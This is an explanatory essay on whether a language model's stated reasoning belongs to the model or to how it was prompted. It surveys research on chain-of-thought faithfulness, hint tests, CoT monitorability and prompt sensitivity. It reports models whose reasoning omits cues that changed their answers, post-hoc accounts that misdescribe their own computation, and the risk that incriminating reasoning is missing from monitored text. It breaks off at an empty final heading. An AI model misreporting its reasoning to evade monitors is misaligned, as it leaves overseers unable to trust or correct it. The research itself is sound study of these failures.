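# Is a language model's explanation a property of the model or of the way it was elicited?

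## What a stated reason is, and the four claims it may be asked to support

Many large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT, write out reasoning before they reply, and nearly all will explain a reply afterwards if asked. Auditors and safety testers use this text, known as *stated reasoning*, as evidence of how a model reached a decision or what it might do next. But the text depends partly on how the tester asked for it.

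In *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, Madur (2026) put 100 moral questions to five models, changing only their "thinking" mode, a setting that makes a model write out reasoning before it replies. The mode was first off or at its minimum, then turned up. The prompt asked for a yes-or-no verdict and for the ethical theory behind it, chosen from six labels. Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed its majority verdict on one question and its label on nine. So on at least eight questions it gave the same verdict in both modes but named a different theory, as if it had appealed to consequences in one mode and to duties in the other. DeepSeek-V3.1 changed its majority verdict on eight questions and its label on 19.

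It is unclear which theory was the model's reason. Some of the change in label may have nothing to do with thinking mode. Madur drew three replies per question in each setting, and the label varied among those three on 4 to 22 of the 100 questions, depending on the model and mode.

Models can also give similar reasoning for opposite answers. *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026) compared pairs of responses in which a model answered the same question under two conditions. When the answers were opposite, the two reasoning texts were 96% as similar to each other as when the answers matched. GPT-4o was the only model whose reasoning changed by a statistically significant amount along with its answer.

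### Where the text comes from

Given some text, a language model computes a probability for every token (a word or a piece of one) that might come next. Software picks one, appends it and runs the model again. The probability of a whole reply w₁ … wₙ to a prompt x is therefore a product:

p(w₁ … wₙ | x) = p(w₁ | x) × p(w₂ | x, w₁) × … × p(wₙ | x, w₁ … wₙ₋₁)

Everything the tester typed is in x, including the question, the instructions and any *exemplars* (worked examples for the model to imitate). The tester also picks the *decoding* rule, which may always pick the most likely token ("greedy" decoding) or sample at random, with a "temperature" that controls how often unlikely tokens are chosen. An explanation is one draw from a distribution that the tester helped to set. *Elicitation* means all of the tester's choices, including tools and thinking budget, and an *elicitation condition* is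 one fixed combination of them.

Greedy decoding, or temperature zero, should remove the randomness of sampling, though it doesn't change the tester's influence. In practice, some randomness remains. In *Necessary or Sufficient?*, Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026) had models match synthetic clients with financial advisors at temperature zero and name the three client features that had most influenced the choice. When they repeated the same request, 93% of the three positions changed on average if the models could name features in their own words, compared with 24% if the prompt supplied a list of 18 permitted names.

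That drop partly reflects the scoring. With free wording, "retirement savings" and "saving for retirement" count as different reasons, so part of the 93% doesn't show whether the model changed its account. Comparing explanations requires separating variation in what the model says from variation in how someone scores it.

Older explanation tools have a version of this problem. SHAP assigns each input a share of the credit for a prediction, and some of its steps are random. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) treats repeated runs of a single query as a distribution over explanations. With language models, the tester's choices affect the explanation much more, because x is free text and any word in it can shift the probabilities.

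### Before the answer and after it

A *chain of thought* is reasoning text that a model writes before its answer and can use in reaching it. *CRAFT* (2026), a paper on telecoms networks, gives the standard formula. With t for the chain of thought and a for the answer,

p(t, a | x) = p(t | x) × p(a | x, t)

The model samples t first and then samples a conditional on t. Together they form a *trace*. A *self-explanation* is an account the model gives when asked, usually afterwards, and it comes from a different distribution, p(e | x, a, q), where q is the follow-up question. By then the model has already written the answer, so e cannot have helped to produce it. Usage varies. *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026), for instance, applies "self-explanation" to both.

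A chain of thought can shape a model's answer, but whether it did in a given case has to be tested. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, trained simple classifiers on models' internal activations at the last token before the chain of thought begins. On most tasks the classifiers predicted the final answer with a score above 0.9, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Pushing the activations along the direction the classifier had found often flipped the answer. In those cases the answer was largely determined before the model wrote any reasoning.

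In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues make the general case against reading a chain of thought as an explanation. They require that a stated reason be sound as reasoning, that the answer depend on it, so that negating the reason would change the conclusion, and that it leave out nothing that mattered. They argue that the design of current models makes the last two conditions hard to meet. A transformer, the architecture behind nearly all of these models, computes along many pathways in parallel, while a written argument goes one sentence at a time and can follow at most one pathway. The pathways are also redundant, which is why deleting a step from a written derivation often doesn't change the answer.

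In their best-known example, researchers traced the internals of Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59. They found that it combined a rough lookup ("something near 36 plus something near 60") with other addition features. When asked how it got the answer, the model described carrying the one, as schoolchildren do. Strictly, this is evidence against self-explanations given after the fact, and it leaves open what a chain of thought written before the answer would have contributed.

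There is also good reason to think that models rely on some chains of thought to reach their answers. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, point out that information in a transformer can get from later layers back to earlier ones only through the text the model has written. For a task that needs enough steps in sequence, the model therefore has to use its chain of thought as working memory. They distinguish this *necessity* to think out loud from a *propensity* to do so, which training or circumstances could remove. The two papers conflict less than their titles suggest. Barez and colleagues draw many of their examples from short sums and multiple-choice questions, where a model may not need to write anything down, and they conclude that a chain of thought is insufficient as an explanation without further checks. Korbak and colleagues agree that it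 is incomplete, and add that even on hard tasks the incriminating part of the reasoning could be missing from the text.

### The hint test

Researchers can rarely see what produced a model's answer, so they add a cause themselves and check whether the stated reasoning mentions it. In the simplest form of this *hint test*, they ask a multiple-choice question and record the answer, say B. They then ask again with a cue added, such as a remark that a professor favours C. If the model now answers C but its stated reasoning doesn't mention the professor, the reasoning has omitted something that changed the answer.

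Passing the test shows less than failing it, because a pass establishes only that the model mentioned this one cue, and the rest of its explanation could still be invented. The tester needs to sample the answer repeatedly, since it can change from B to C by chance, and needs a *judge* (a person, a program or another model) to decide what counts as a mention.

The verdict also depends on which text the judge reads. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026) tested misleading hints on 12 models that expose their thinking separately from the visible answer, and collected 10,506 replies that chose the hinted wrong option. Words associated with the hint appeared only in the thinking in 55.4% of these replies, and only in the answer in 0.5%. Keyword matching is a crude measure, and some of the replies would probably have been wrong in the same way without a hint. Still, a tester who read only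 the answers would have judged these models very differently from one who read the thinking.

### Faithful, plausible, monitorable

The hint test tests *faithfulness*, the degree to which stated reasoning reports what produced the answer. *Plausibility* is how convincing the reasoning seems to a human reader, and a prompt can raise one while lowering the other. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) had models edit a text so that their own decision about it would change. An edit is faithful, in a behavioural sense, if it does change the decision. One style of prompt that guided the model with a rationale led to edits that were smaller and agreed better with the evidence people pick out, but were less faithful.

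A consistent explanation is not necessarily faithful either. *Do explanations generalize across large reasoning models?* (2026) lists consistency as a separate dimension, and the advisor experiment shows why. Pawar and colleagues chose the fixed list of names because it gave repeatable answers, then changed the client features one at a time to see which ones changed the recommendation. In 57.6% of cases, a feature the model had not cited changed the recommendation more often than the weakest of the three it had cited.

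*Monitorability* is the degree to which a reader can tell what a model is doing from its output and reasoning. It depends on the reader as well as the text. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) measures faithfulness and monitorability differently. For faithfulness, a second model reads the chain of thought and predicts how the first will answer an altered question. For monitorability, a monitor reads the chain of thought and has to detect that an intervention changed the answer. *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) notes that a chain of thought can help a monitor without being a faithful account of how the model reached its answer.

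Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, describe one case with evidence of faithfulness but not monitorability, and another with the reverse. In the first, a model looked for security flaws in code. Blocking an internal direction linked to one of its stated reasoning steps changed 15 of 59 verdicts, against 5 to 11 for random directions, which is modest evidence that the step had something to do with the answer. But a jury of three other models, given the code, the reasoning and the reference answer, graded the analyses correctly only 42% of the time. Marking every analysis "correct" would have scored 53%. In the second case, a monitor correctly identified the answers that a hint had changed, but seven analyses of the model's internals failed to isolate a compact mechanism behind the change. A rule that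 used only the final answer did just as well as the monitor, so the monitor's success is little evidence about the reasoning text.

### Whose reason is it?

One view is that a language model's explanation is a property of the model. The best evidence for this is an experiment in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), in which a predictor read a model's explanation of one answer and used it to guess the model's other answers. The experimenters then replaced that explanation with one that a model from a different family gave for the same answer. The predictions got worse in all five model families, which should not have happened if any sensible explanation would do. In one case, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would soon quit. GPT-5.2's explanation focused on short tenure, and Claude's on a mix of low salary, junior position, age and education. Only GPT-5.2's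 explanation led the predictor to guess correctly what GPT-5.2 would do next.

Some habits of explanation also persist when sampling settings change. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, asked models pairs of opposite questions ("Is X bigger than Y?" and "Is Y bigger than X?") and counted the pairs in which a model's reasoning systematically reached the same answer both times. The individual texts were random draws, but for GPT-4o-mini the share of such pairs hardly changed across three temperatures (13.1%, 13.7% and 12.7%).

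Someone who holds this view will want to interfere as little as possible. *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?* (2026) studies models deciding whether two database records match. It does not tell the models how to work out an explanation, because that would "change the object of study". But its prompt defines two kinds of explanation and prescribes the output format. Every explanation is a response to some request, and it is hard to say which request would be neutral.

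The second answer is that the explanation belongs to the procedure. Cai, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?*, had three open models of 12 to 14 billion parameters play survey respondents with views on affordable housing. One format asked for only a choice, and another asked for a brief explanation and then a choice. Between 20.6% and 35.3% of the choices differed between the formats, though chance accounts for some of those differences because the models sampled at temperature 0.7. On this view, the request for a reason is part of the questionnaire and can change the choice that the reason is supposed to explain. Cai and colleagues accordingly treat the wording of the explanations as a feature of the text and not as a measure of hidden reasoning. But the procedure can't fully account for the explanation, because GPT-5.2 and Claude gave different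 reasons for the same prediction about the same employee.

Perhaps, then, an explanation belongs to the model and the elicitation method together. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) gave four models everyday disputes from a Reddit forum and varied only how they asked for a judgment. They changed whether the verdict or the explanation came first, where the instructions appeared, and whether there were any instructions at all. Models reached the same verdict under all three of the protocols compared in only 35.7% of cases. The authors conclude that narrative form and task structure "co-produced" the judgments, and they object to treating results from a single way of asking as a property of the model. Their figures concern verdicts more than reasons, and part of the disagreement comes from the scoring, because another model had to sort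 the free-form replies into five categories, a task on which two human annotators agreed only moderately.

An example from Arcuschin and colleagues closely fits the pair view. They asked Gemini 2.5 Flash whether the Ajay River, in India, is south of Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. It correctly answered no in 198 of 200 attempts, and in the example they print, it reasoned from the two hemispheres. With the places reversed, the right answer is yes, but it answered no in 126 of 200 attempts. In the printed example for that question, it no longer used the hemispheres and reasoned instead that "south of" means little between continents. The tendency to answer no seems to come from the model, while the order of the place names seems to have determined which argument it gave.

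The pair view is plainly right as a description of any single text, but it isn't much help to an auditor. The auditor still wants to know how much of what a model says would stay the same if it were asked in a different way.

### Trait and method

Psychologists have long had this problem. Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske's 1959 paper on the multitrait-multimethod matrix treated every test score as the joint product of a trait and a method. A high score on an anxiety questionnaire reflects both the person's anxiety and how the person answers questionnaires, such as a tendency to agree with whatever the form proposes. Score differences due to the trait are called *trait variance*, those due to the method are called *method variance*, and the two can't be separated using a single score.

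They proposed measuring several traits, each by several methods, and comparing the correlations. Scores for the same trait should agree across methods. They should also agree more closely than scores for different traits measured by the same method, because otherwise the method is producing the agreement.

The idea applies fairly directly to models' explanations. We could score two features, such as how much weight the explanations give to a client's age and how often they admit doubt. Across a range of models, we would score both features in the chain of thought and again in replies to a follow-up question. If the age scores from the two sources correlate, and do so more strongly than the age and doubt scores within either source, then the age score reflects something about the models. *Generalizability theory*, a later branch of psychometrics, goes further and estimates how much of the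 variation comes from each choice the tester made.

Finding the same explanation across methods of elicitation would still not establish that it is faithful. A model that describes carrying the one in its chain of thought, in its follow-up answer and in a ranked list of reasons has a stable tendency to give a wrong account of its own arithmetic.

### Four claims

How much method variance matters depends on what someone wants the explanation to prove. Li and colleagues propose that each claim about a model's reasoning carry a "licensing statement", which identifies the property at issue and the text examined, and marks each link in the argument as supported, unsupported or assumed. A claim also needs to specify the conditions under which it is meant to hold. People often use the same words for four different claims.

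| Claim | Example | Variation between elicitation conditions |
|---|---|---|
| What drove this one answer | "It picked this advisor because of the client's age." | Irrelevant |
| How the model explains itself in one fixed deployment | "In our app, the factors it cites are the ones that matter." | Irrelevant, though repeated draws under the one condition need averaging |
| How it explains itself across all admissible conditions | "This model reports its reasons accurately." | Error to average, with its size reported |
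| Whether any condition within a given user's reach brings out a behaviour | "A customer could get it to hide a factor it used." | Something to search through |

**This one answer.** The model produced the answer once, under one condition, so how it would have explained itself under another prompt has no bearing on what caused it. Testing the claim requires an intervention, such as changing the client's age in that same prompt or altering the activations while the model processes it, to see whether the recommendation changes. An auditor can also hold the answer fixed and ask for the reason in several wordings. If the accounts conflict, they can't all be complete, and no single one deserves much trust. If they agree, the auditor has learned only that the account is stable across those wordings.

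A claim about **one fixed deployment** covers only the prompt, decoding rule and tools the operator has already chosen, so the tester doesn't need to know what other prompts would elicit. Traces still vary by chance and from one user's case to another, so the tester should average over many traces from inputs like those real users send. The findings of Pawar and colleagues are of this kind. They hold for a fixed list of names at temperature zero, and Pawar and colleagues warn that other prompts and sampling settings may give different patterns. A claim like this applies only until the operator edits the prompt or the provider changes the model.

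**All admissible conditions.** *Admissible conditions* are the conditions under which a claim is meant to hold, and *elicitation variance* is how much a result changes when the tester swaps one of them for another. To test a claim about the model in general, the tester samples from these conditions and reports the average result and the spread. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva found that small edits to the text of a dispute flipped only 7.5% of verdicts, hardly more than changed when the same prompt was rerun. When they moved the instructions or reversed the order of verdict and explanation, about a third of verdicts disagreed. A tester who admits only edits to the text will therefore report a much steadier model. The average can also mislead, because if a model cites salary under half the conditions and tenure under the other half, the mean doesn't describe any explanation a user will see.

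**Any condition within reach.** Write r(c) for the rate at which a behaviour appears under condition c. This claim concerns the maximum of r(c), whereas the general claim concerns its mean. Suppose the behaviour is hiding a factor the model used, and its rate is 90% under one condition and zero under the other 199. The mean is only 0.45%, which could be mistaken for noise, but a user who finds that one condition will usually see the behaviour. The tester therefore has to search for such conditions and state which kind of user the search represents. A customer in a chat window controls only the messages, a developer with programming access also sets the system prompt and the sampling, and someone who holds the weights can retrain the model. One confirmed instance establishes the claim. A search that finds nothing is evidence against it only to the extent that the tester matched that user's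 effort and tools.

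## Changing the wording, layout and worked examples in the prompt

To find out whether a model's explanations hold across admissible conditions, a tester has to try more than one prompt. *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity* (2026) lists features that earlier research linked to different outputs, including the choice and order of exemplars, the definitions of labels and the phrasing. A tester can also change the layout, the role that the prompt gives the model and the kind of explanation it requests. Most of that earlier research concerns answers. Fewer experiments have tested explanations, and some of those found large effects while others found almost none.

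### Exemplars that give the answer away

In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Miles Turpin and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 questions from 13 tasks in BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning problems. In one version, they reordered the multiple-choice options in the prompt's worked examples so that the correct answer was always "(A)". The examples were still accurate, but a model could now follow the pattern instead of working out the answer. When the researchers biased the models towards a wrong option, the models frequently wrote a chain of thought defending it and systematically failed to mention the pattern. Across the different ways of biasing the prompt, accuracy fell by as much as 36%.

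Both models are long out of date, but the design still matters because a tester can create such a pattern by accident. If a prompt contains three randomly chosen yes-or-no examples, and the two answers are equally common, all three examples will have the same answer a quarter of the time.

Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, ran similar tests on reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem at length before answering. In one test, they put a small black square next to the correct option in every exemplar and next to a possibly wrong option in the new question. They kept the replies in which the model had switched to the marked option, and used a judge model to check whether the chain of thought described the square as influencing the answer. Repeating the cue did not count. They also tried cues that did not involve exemplars.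 The percentages below are the share of switched answers for which the chain of thought described the cue as an influence.

| Cue | QwQ-32B-Preview | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | DeepSeek-R1 | Best non-reasoning model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A professor's opinion | 47% | 68% | 59% | 13% |
| A long argument for one option | 16% | 47% | 34% | 2% |
| A black square in the exemplars | 17% | 35% | 25% | 3% |
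| An answer planted in the model's own earlier turn | 10% | 0% | 6% | 0% |

In another test with worked examples, the prompt included the question itself with a wrong label, along with a warning that some labels might be wrong. Gemini's responses acknowledged this cue 49% of the time, compared with 2% for the best non-reasoning model.

The reasoning models did much better than the others, but the result for any one model depends heavily on the cue. A tester would conclude that Gemini usually admits what influenced it if the only cue were the professor, and that it never does if the only cue were the planted answer. *A Closer Look at Bias and Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2025) graded its cues by difficulty and also found that the cue mattered. Reasoning models mentioned the easy and medium cues more often than other models did, but neither group often mentioned the difficult ones. How often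 a model mentions an obvious hint is therefore a poor guide to how it will treat a pattern hidden in its worked examples.

Chance also affects these figures. Chua and Evans found that models switched answers on about 1% to 5% of questions because of randomness or unrelated changes to the prompt, while the cues made the reasoning models switch on roughly 10% to 30%. In some of the replies that didn't mention a cue, the cue may not have influenced the answer. Herrewijnen and colleagues similarly object that faithfulness tests in general alter the input and attribute any change in output to the alteration's meaning, though removing a comma can also change a model's output. A sensible control is to insert text about as long as the cue that doesn't favour any option, and count how many answers change.

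These rates come from early-2025 models and shouldn't be applied to current ones. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* argues that tests of this kind stop working as models improve, because a model that ignores the cue leaves the tester with no switched answers to check. If a current model ignores the black square, the tester learns that the cue didn't change its answers, but not whether its explanations are faithful.

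### Exemplars that show how to explain

Worked examples often include explanations as well as answers, and a model tends to imitate the length and style of those explanations, which can distort a faithfulness score. Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2024), in *The Probabilities Also Matter*, gave Llama 2 models 20 examples with explanations written by human annotators. They then inserted a random adjective or adverb into each new question and recorded how far the added word shifted the model's answer probabilities and whether the model's explanation contained that word.

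When an inserted word changed the largest model's answer, the model's explanation left that word out 24% of the time on ECQA, a set of common-sense questions with long human explanations. The figure was 29% on e-SNLI, where the model judges how two sentences relate. The ECQA explanations repeated so much of the question that they mentioned uninfluential words nearly as often as influential ones, so their lower omission rate is weak evidence that they were more faithful. The correlation between a word's effect and its appearance in the explanation was only 0.08 on ECQA, compared with 0.41 on e-SNLI. The two sets differ in their questions as well as their worked examples, so the examples may not account for the whole gap. Siegel and colleagues nonetheless warn that example explanations can affect faithfulness as much as the choice of model does.

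A tester can also change the length by asking. Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025), in *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale*, used prompts that requested either "concise" or "comprehensive" explanations, and found a way to use the difference. They again inserted words into questions and measured two rates:

H = the share of words that changed the answer which the explanation mentions

F = the share of words that did not change the answer which the explanation mentions

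Longer explanations tend to raise both H and F. Suppose a model has H = 30% and F = 5% under the concise prompt, and H = 80% and F = 50% under the comprehensive one. H alone would make the model look far more faithful under the comprehensive prompt, because it leaves out the rise in F. Siegel and colleagues plot both points, with F on the horizontal axis and H on the vertical, and measure the area under the line that joins them to the corners (0, 0) and (1, 1). In this invented example the area is about 0.7. An area of 0.5 would mean that mentions carry no information about whether the word mattered, and an area of 1 would mean that they indicate it perfectly. The area covers a range of explanation lengths, so the tester doesn't have to choose and justify a single one. Siegel and colleagues found that larger and more capable models were more faithful on this measure and on the others they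 used.

Researchers disagree about whether exemplars should contain explanations. Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024), in *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?*, left them out because a correct exemplar would need a true account of how the model reaches its decisions, which no human can write. But exemplars can teach a model what kind of explanation to produce even if their content isn't true of that model. *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?*, the study of models that match database records, included ten solved pairs with explanations in one of its prompts. When ChatGPT-5 and Llama 3.1 8B explained which fields had mattered, this prompt produced significantly better explanations than one with no exemplars. Asking for reasoning steps without exemplars produced most of the same improvement, so the exemplars may have added little.

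The source of the example explanations matters too. *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues, 2026) compared explanations from people, from the model under test and from another model, on six benchmarks with four models. On classification tasks, adding explanations to the examples in the prompt often raised accuracy. Explanations from another model were competitive with human ones, while the benefit of a model's own explanations depended more on which ones the researchers selected. Even shuffling the explanations between examples did not remove all of the benefit. The study measured only the models' answers, not the explanations they went on to write, but its results mean that adding explanations to a prompt can change the answer that the tester wants explained.

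### Three prompts for the same records

The study of database records also tested how much a self-explanation changes with the prompt. Claude Sonnet 4.6, ChatGPT-5 and Llama 3.1 8B scored how much each field, such as title or price, contributed to the decision, and made edits to the records that should reverse the decision. One prompt contained only the instructions ("zero-shot"), one also asked for intermediate reasoning steps, and the third included the ten solved pairs.

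The researchers ranked the fields by score and compared the rankings from different prompts using Kendall's tau. If there are no ties,

τ = (C − D) / (C + D)

where C is the number of pairs of fields that both rankings put in the same order, and D is the number that they put in opposite orders. Identical rankings give 1, unrelated ones give about 0, and reversed ones give −1. For Claude and Llama, tau was often between 0 and 0.5. Even at 0.5, the rankings disagree about the order of one pair of fields in four. ChatGPT-5 was steadier, with an average of about 0.6, or one pair in five.

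Those figures may overstate the disagreement. Most of the datasets have only three to eight fields, and a small change in the order of a short list lowers tau a lot. Swapping two neighbours in a ranking of four fields, for example, lowers it from 1 to 0.67. The researchers also compared the text of the edited records, using word counts that gave more weight to rare words, and found close agreement between prompts in some cases and little in others.

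Sampling noise probably explains only part of this. The researchers set the temperature to zero, and their measurements varied by less than 5% over five repeats. But they reported averages, which can stay stable even when individual rankings change. Anyone who copies this design should also compare the rankings from repeated runs of the same prompt.

Claude's rankings agreed less across prompts than ChatGPT-5's did, but the faithfulness of its explanations hardly changed. The researchers measured faithfulness by removing the fields or words that the model had ranked highest and seeing how far its matching performance fell, and by checking whether the edited records reversed the decision. Only 2 of 12 comparisons between prompts showed a significant difference in faithfulness for Claude. A stable faithfulness score therefore doesn't show that the explanations are stable. Claude's scores may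 have changed little because the records contain redundant information. If a camera's title contains its model number, an explanation that ranks the title first could score as well as one that ranks the model number first.

The same study uses this disagreement in a hybrid method, which collects the top features from all three prompts and keeps those that appear most often. It then changes only these features to see which ones affect the decision. The results were about as good as those of full explanation methods, which try many more changes, at up to a tenth of the cost.

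### A prompt that makes explanations look better

*An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* compared three ways of asking a model to edit a text so that its own verdict on the text would change. Ten open models, with 1 to 72 billion parameters, judged whether film reviews were positive and whether one sentence followed from another. The baseline prompt told the model its verdict and asked for the smallest edit that would reverse it. A "chat-history" prompt made the request in the same conversation as the original verdict. A "rationale-guided" prompt first had the model list the words that had caused the verdict, then let it change only those words. The researchers gave each edited text back to the model and counted how often the verdict flipped.

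The rationale-guided edits stayed closest to the original text in 15 of the 20 combinations of model and task, and they fell most often on the evidence that human annotators had marked, also in 15. The chat-history prompt flipped the most verdicts in 12 of the 20. The authors suggest that the guided edits may reflect the structure of the prompt rather than the model's own decision process.

However, their full results don't show a consistent loss of faithfulness. Averaged over the 20 combinations, the flip rate was 62% with the baseline prompt, 65% with the chat history and 63% with the guided rationale. The guided prompt lowered the rate for the three largest Qwen models on both tasks, including from 94% to 83% for the 72-billion-parameter model on film reviews. But for the 70-billion-parameter Llama model, the rate rose from 82% to 89% on the same reviews and hardly changed on the sentence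 pairs. So the guided prompt reliably made explanations look better, but its effect on faithfulness depended on the model.

Pawar and colleagues also found no clear pattern when they tried four procedures for improving models' explanations of their choice of financial advisor and their ratings of risky prompts. In one, the model wrote an explanation, criticised it and revised it. In another, it imagined how its decision would change if the input were different. None of the four consistently brought the features the models cited closer to those that affected their decisions. A tester shouldn't assume that an elaborate request makes an explanation truer, though it may make it more considered.

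### Where explanations stayed stable

Good evidence of stability comes from the predictor experiments in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. The predictor guessed each answer twice, first without the model's explanation and then with it. If A₀ is the predictor's accuracy without the explanation and A₁ its accuracy with it, the score is

(A₁ − A₀) / (1 − A₀)

which is the share of the predictor's errors that the explanation removes. Across 18 models, this ranged from 11% to 37%, so explanations from the best models removed about a third of the errors.

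To see whether the score depended on the wording, the researchers gave Qwen3-32B three versions of the prompt on heart disease, income and breast cancer data. They changed only the role. For heart disease, the model was a "medical diagnosis assistant", a physician or a cardiologist. The equivalent versions across the three datasets scored as follows:

| Role in the prompt | Share of errors removed | 95% interval |
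|---|---|---|
| Generic | 27.4% | 23.7 to 30.8 |
| Professional | 29.9% | 26.4 to 33.4 |
| Specialist | 26.3% | 22.8 to 29.7 |

The intervals overlap, and the researchers found no significant effect. The result is real but narrow, because it covers one model and the instructions, answer format and options for stating confidence were the same each time. The intervals are also wide enough to hide a difference of a few points. Finally, the researchers compared scores, which in Claude's case stayed much the same while its rankings of database fields changed.

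Madsen and colleagues had earlier found similar stability in Llama 2 70B. They asked for classifications and explanations in a neutral form ("What is the sentiment"), in terms of what "you" would say, or in terms of what "a human" would say. They also varied whether the prompt marked missing words as "redacted" or "removed". Neither change had much effect on how often the explanations were faithful.

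It is a little odd that "you" and "a human" gave such similar results. If the model were using knowledge of its own workings, we might expect a question about human judgment to produce a different and less faithful explanation. As a possible reason for the similarity, Madsen and colleagues mention that a model could give faithful explanations without knowing anything about itself if it imitated people well enough, both when classifying a text and when explaining the classification. Stability under rewording is compatible with both self-knowledge and imitation.

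Other experiments with reworded prompts measured changes in the model's labels rather than its reasons, but they help in choosing paraphrases. *Global Automation Atlas* (2026) used Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite to label work tasks as exposed to automation or not, and GPT-5.4 to write three paraphrases of the prompt. The paraphrases changed the sentence structure and the order of the sections but kept every permitted value, numeric threshold and consistency rule. On a sample of 1,000 tasks, the new labels matched the originals 89%, 87% and 84% of the time.

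*Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) found larger effects in a prompt about investors. Replacing words with synonyms moved the results by about 3 percentage points, which was not statistically significant, but turning verbs into nouns moved them by 16.5 points. Restructuring the clauses gave results that differed from those of the other versions by 8 to 28 points. Swapping synonyms is therefore a lenient test of whether results depend on a prompt's wording.

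### Why the results differ

These experiments disagree partly because their prompts ask different things. Telling a model that it is a cardiologist instead of a physician doesn't change the question, but asking it to list the important words is a different question from asking it to edit the text so that its answer changes. Madsen and colleagues found that the role hardly affected Llama 2 70B, but that its edits were faithful only for film reviews, and its lists of important words only for two other tasks, one of them a simple puzzle about where people are. For sentiment, the most faithful explanations were edits for Llama 2, lists of important words for Mistral, and texts with the important words blanked out for Falcon 40B.

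A "why" question can have two meanings. Pawar and colleagues tested whether a feature was *necessary*, meaning that changing it would change the decision, and whether it was *sufficient*, meaning that the decision would stay the same if the model were given only that feature. Suppose a client is both old and rich, and either fact alone would lead the model to the same advisor. Age and wealth are then each sufficient, but neither is necessary.

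In practice, a feature's necessity and its sufficiency often differ. When Pawar and colleagues ranked the features each model cited, first by necessity and then by sufficiency, the two rankings correlated at only 0.18 to 0.35 for the choice of advisor. Their prompt told the models to consider both. If one tester's wording emphasises "what would have changed your mind?" and another's emphasises "what settled it?", a perfectly faithful model should give them different answers.

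The database study found the same thing when it checked whether the fields a model changed to reverse its decision were among those it had scored as most important. For ChatGPT-5, only 32% to 37% were, depending on the prompt. The study also asked models to score single words instead of whole fields. Averaging the word scores in each field produced a ranking that often had almost no correlation with the model's direct ranking of the fields. This mismatch is harder to excuse, because a field's importance should be related to the importance of its words.

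The rankings in the database study disagreed even though all three prompts requested the same scores and edits, so a different question can't explain everything. Perhaps the models had no settled ranking to report. Or perhaps the prompt changed how they reached the decision, since a model that works through the fields in order may rely on different ones from a model that answers at once. In that case, both rankings could be accurate. A tester can distinguish these possibilities by removing the top-ranked fields under each prompt separately. If removing price changes the decision under one prompt but not the other, the change in the explanation reflects a change in what drove the decision.

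It can also be unclear what counts as a change in the model's situation. In *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance* (2026), models had access to a tool called "reset_state", which did nothing to their task. After using it, they reported finding the work less aversive. Claude Opus 4.5's rating fell from 4.0 to 2.6 by the next step, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 4.7 to 3.1, and both were still well below their starting point five steps later. The paper treats this as a failure, because the task hadn't changed and so a faithful report shouldn't have either. One could object that the text in front of a model is a large part of its state, and that this text now recorded a reset. But an auditor should still worry, because the label on a useless tool was enough to change the models' reports.

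### Do two prompts ask the same thing?

Before comparing explanations, a tester needs a way to decide, without looking at the model's answers, whether two prompts ask the same question. If the tester judged by the answers, any prompt that produced a different explanation would count as a different question, and no model could fail the test.

*When Stability Fails* (2026) shows how this problem arises. Researchers gave models two prompts, close in meaning, for prioritising genes from the same set. Each prompt produced very stable lists when repeated, but the lists differed between prompts. The paper suggests that the wording may have acted as a hidden decision variable. It also acknowledges that the prompts differed slightly in emphasis, so the models may have been correctly following different instructions. It is hard to tell afterwards which explanation is right.

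A better test looks only at the prompts. Two prompts ask the same question if every answer that would be correct for one would also be correct for the other, where "correct" means true of the model's behaviour. The tester can apply it in four steps, the first three of them before running anything:

1. Write down what would make an answer to each prompt correct. This includes whose decision it is about, which features the answer may name and how many, and whether it should name what would change the decision or what would be enough to produce it.
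2. Try to think of an answer that would be correct for one prompt and wrong for the other. A single example is enough to show that the questions differ.
3. Check that the labels, thresholds and required output fields are identical.
4. After running the prompts, check whether the model made the same decision under both. If it didn't, there are two decisions to explain. Compare explanations only where the decisions match, and report how often they didn't.

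The "physician" and "cardiologist" prompts pass easily, because the records, instructions and question are the same in both. The "concise" and "comprehensive" prompts fail, because an explanation that names two of five influential features could be a good answer to the first but an incomplete answer to the second. The "you" and "a human" prompts also fail, even though Llama 2 gave similar results for both, because something true of human readers may be false of the model.

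The effect of changing the wording can also depend on the task. Madsen and colleagues sometimes named the answer that an edit should produce and sometimes just asked for an edit that would change the current answer. The two requests are equivalent for film reviews, where the only alternative to positive is negative. A multiple-choice question has several other options, so an edit could satisfy the vaguer prompt and fail the specific one. The change of wording made a difference only on the multiple-choice tasks.

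How strict the test should be depends on who will rely on the claim. It may be too strict for some uses, since almost any rewording shifts the emphasis a little and a determined critic could always find an answer that fits one version better. But if an operator's staff might write either version without noticing a difference, both are admissible conditions. If the model's answers to them disagree, that counts against a general claim about the model, even if a careful reader could tell the two questions apart.

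### Which variants to run

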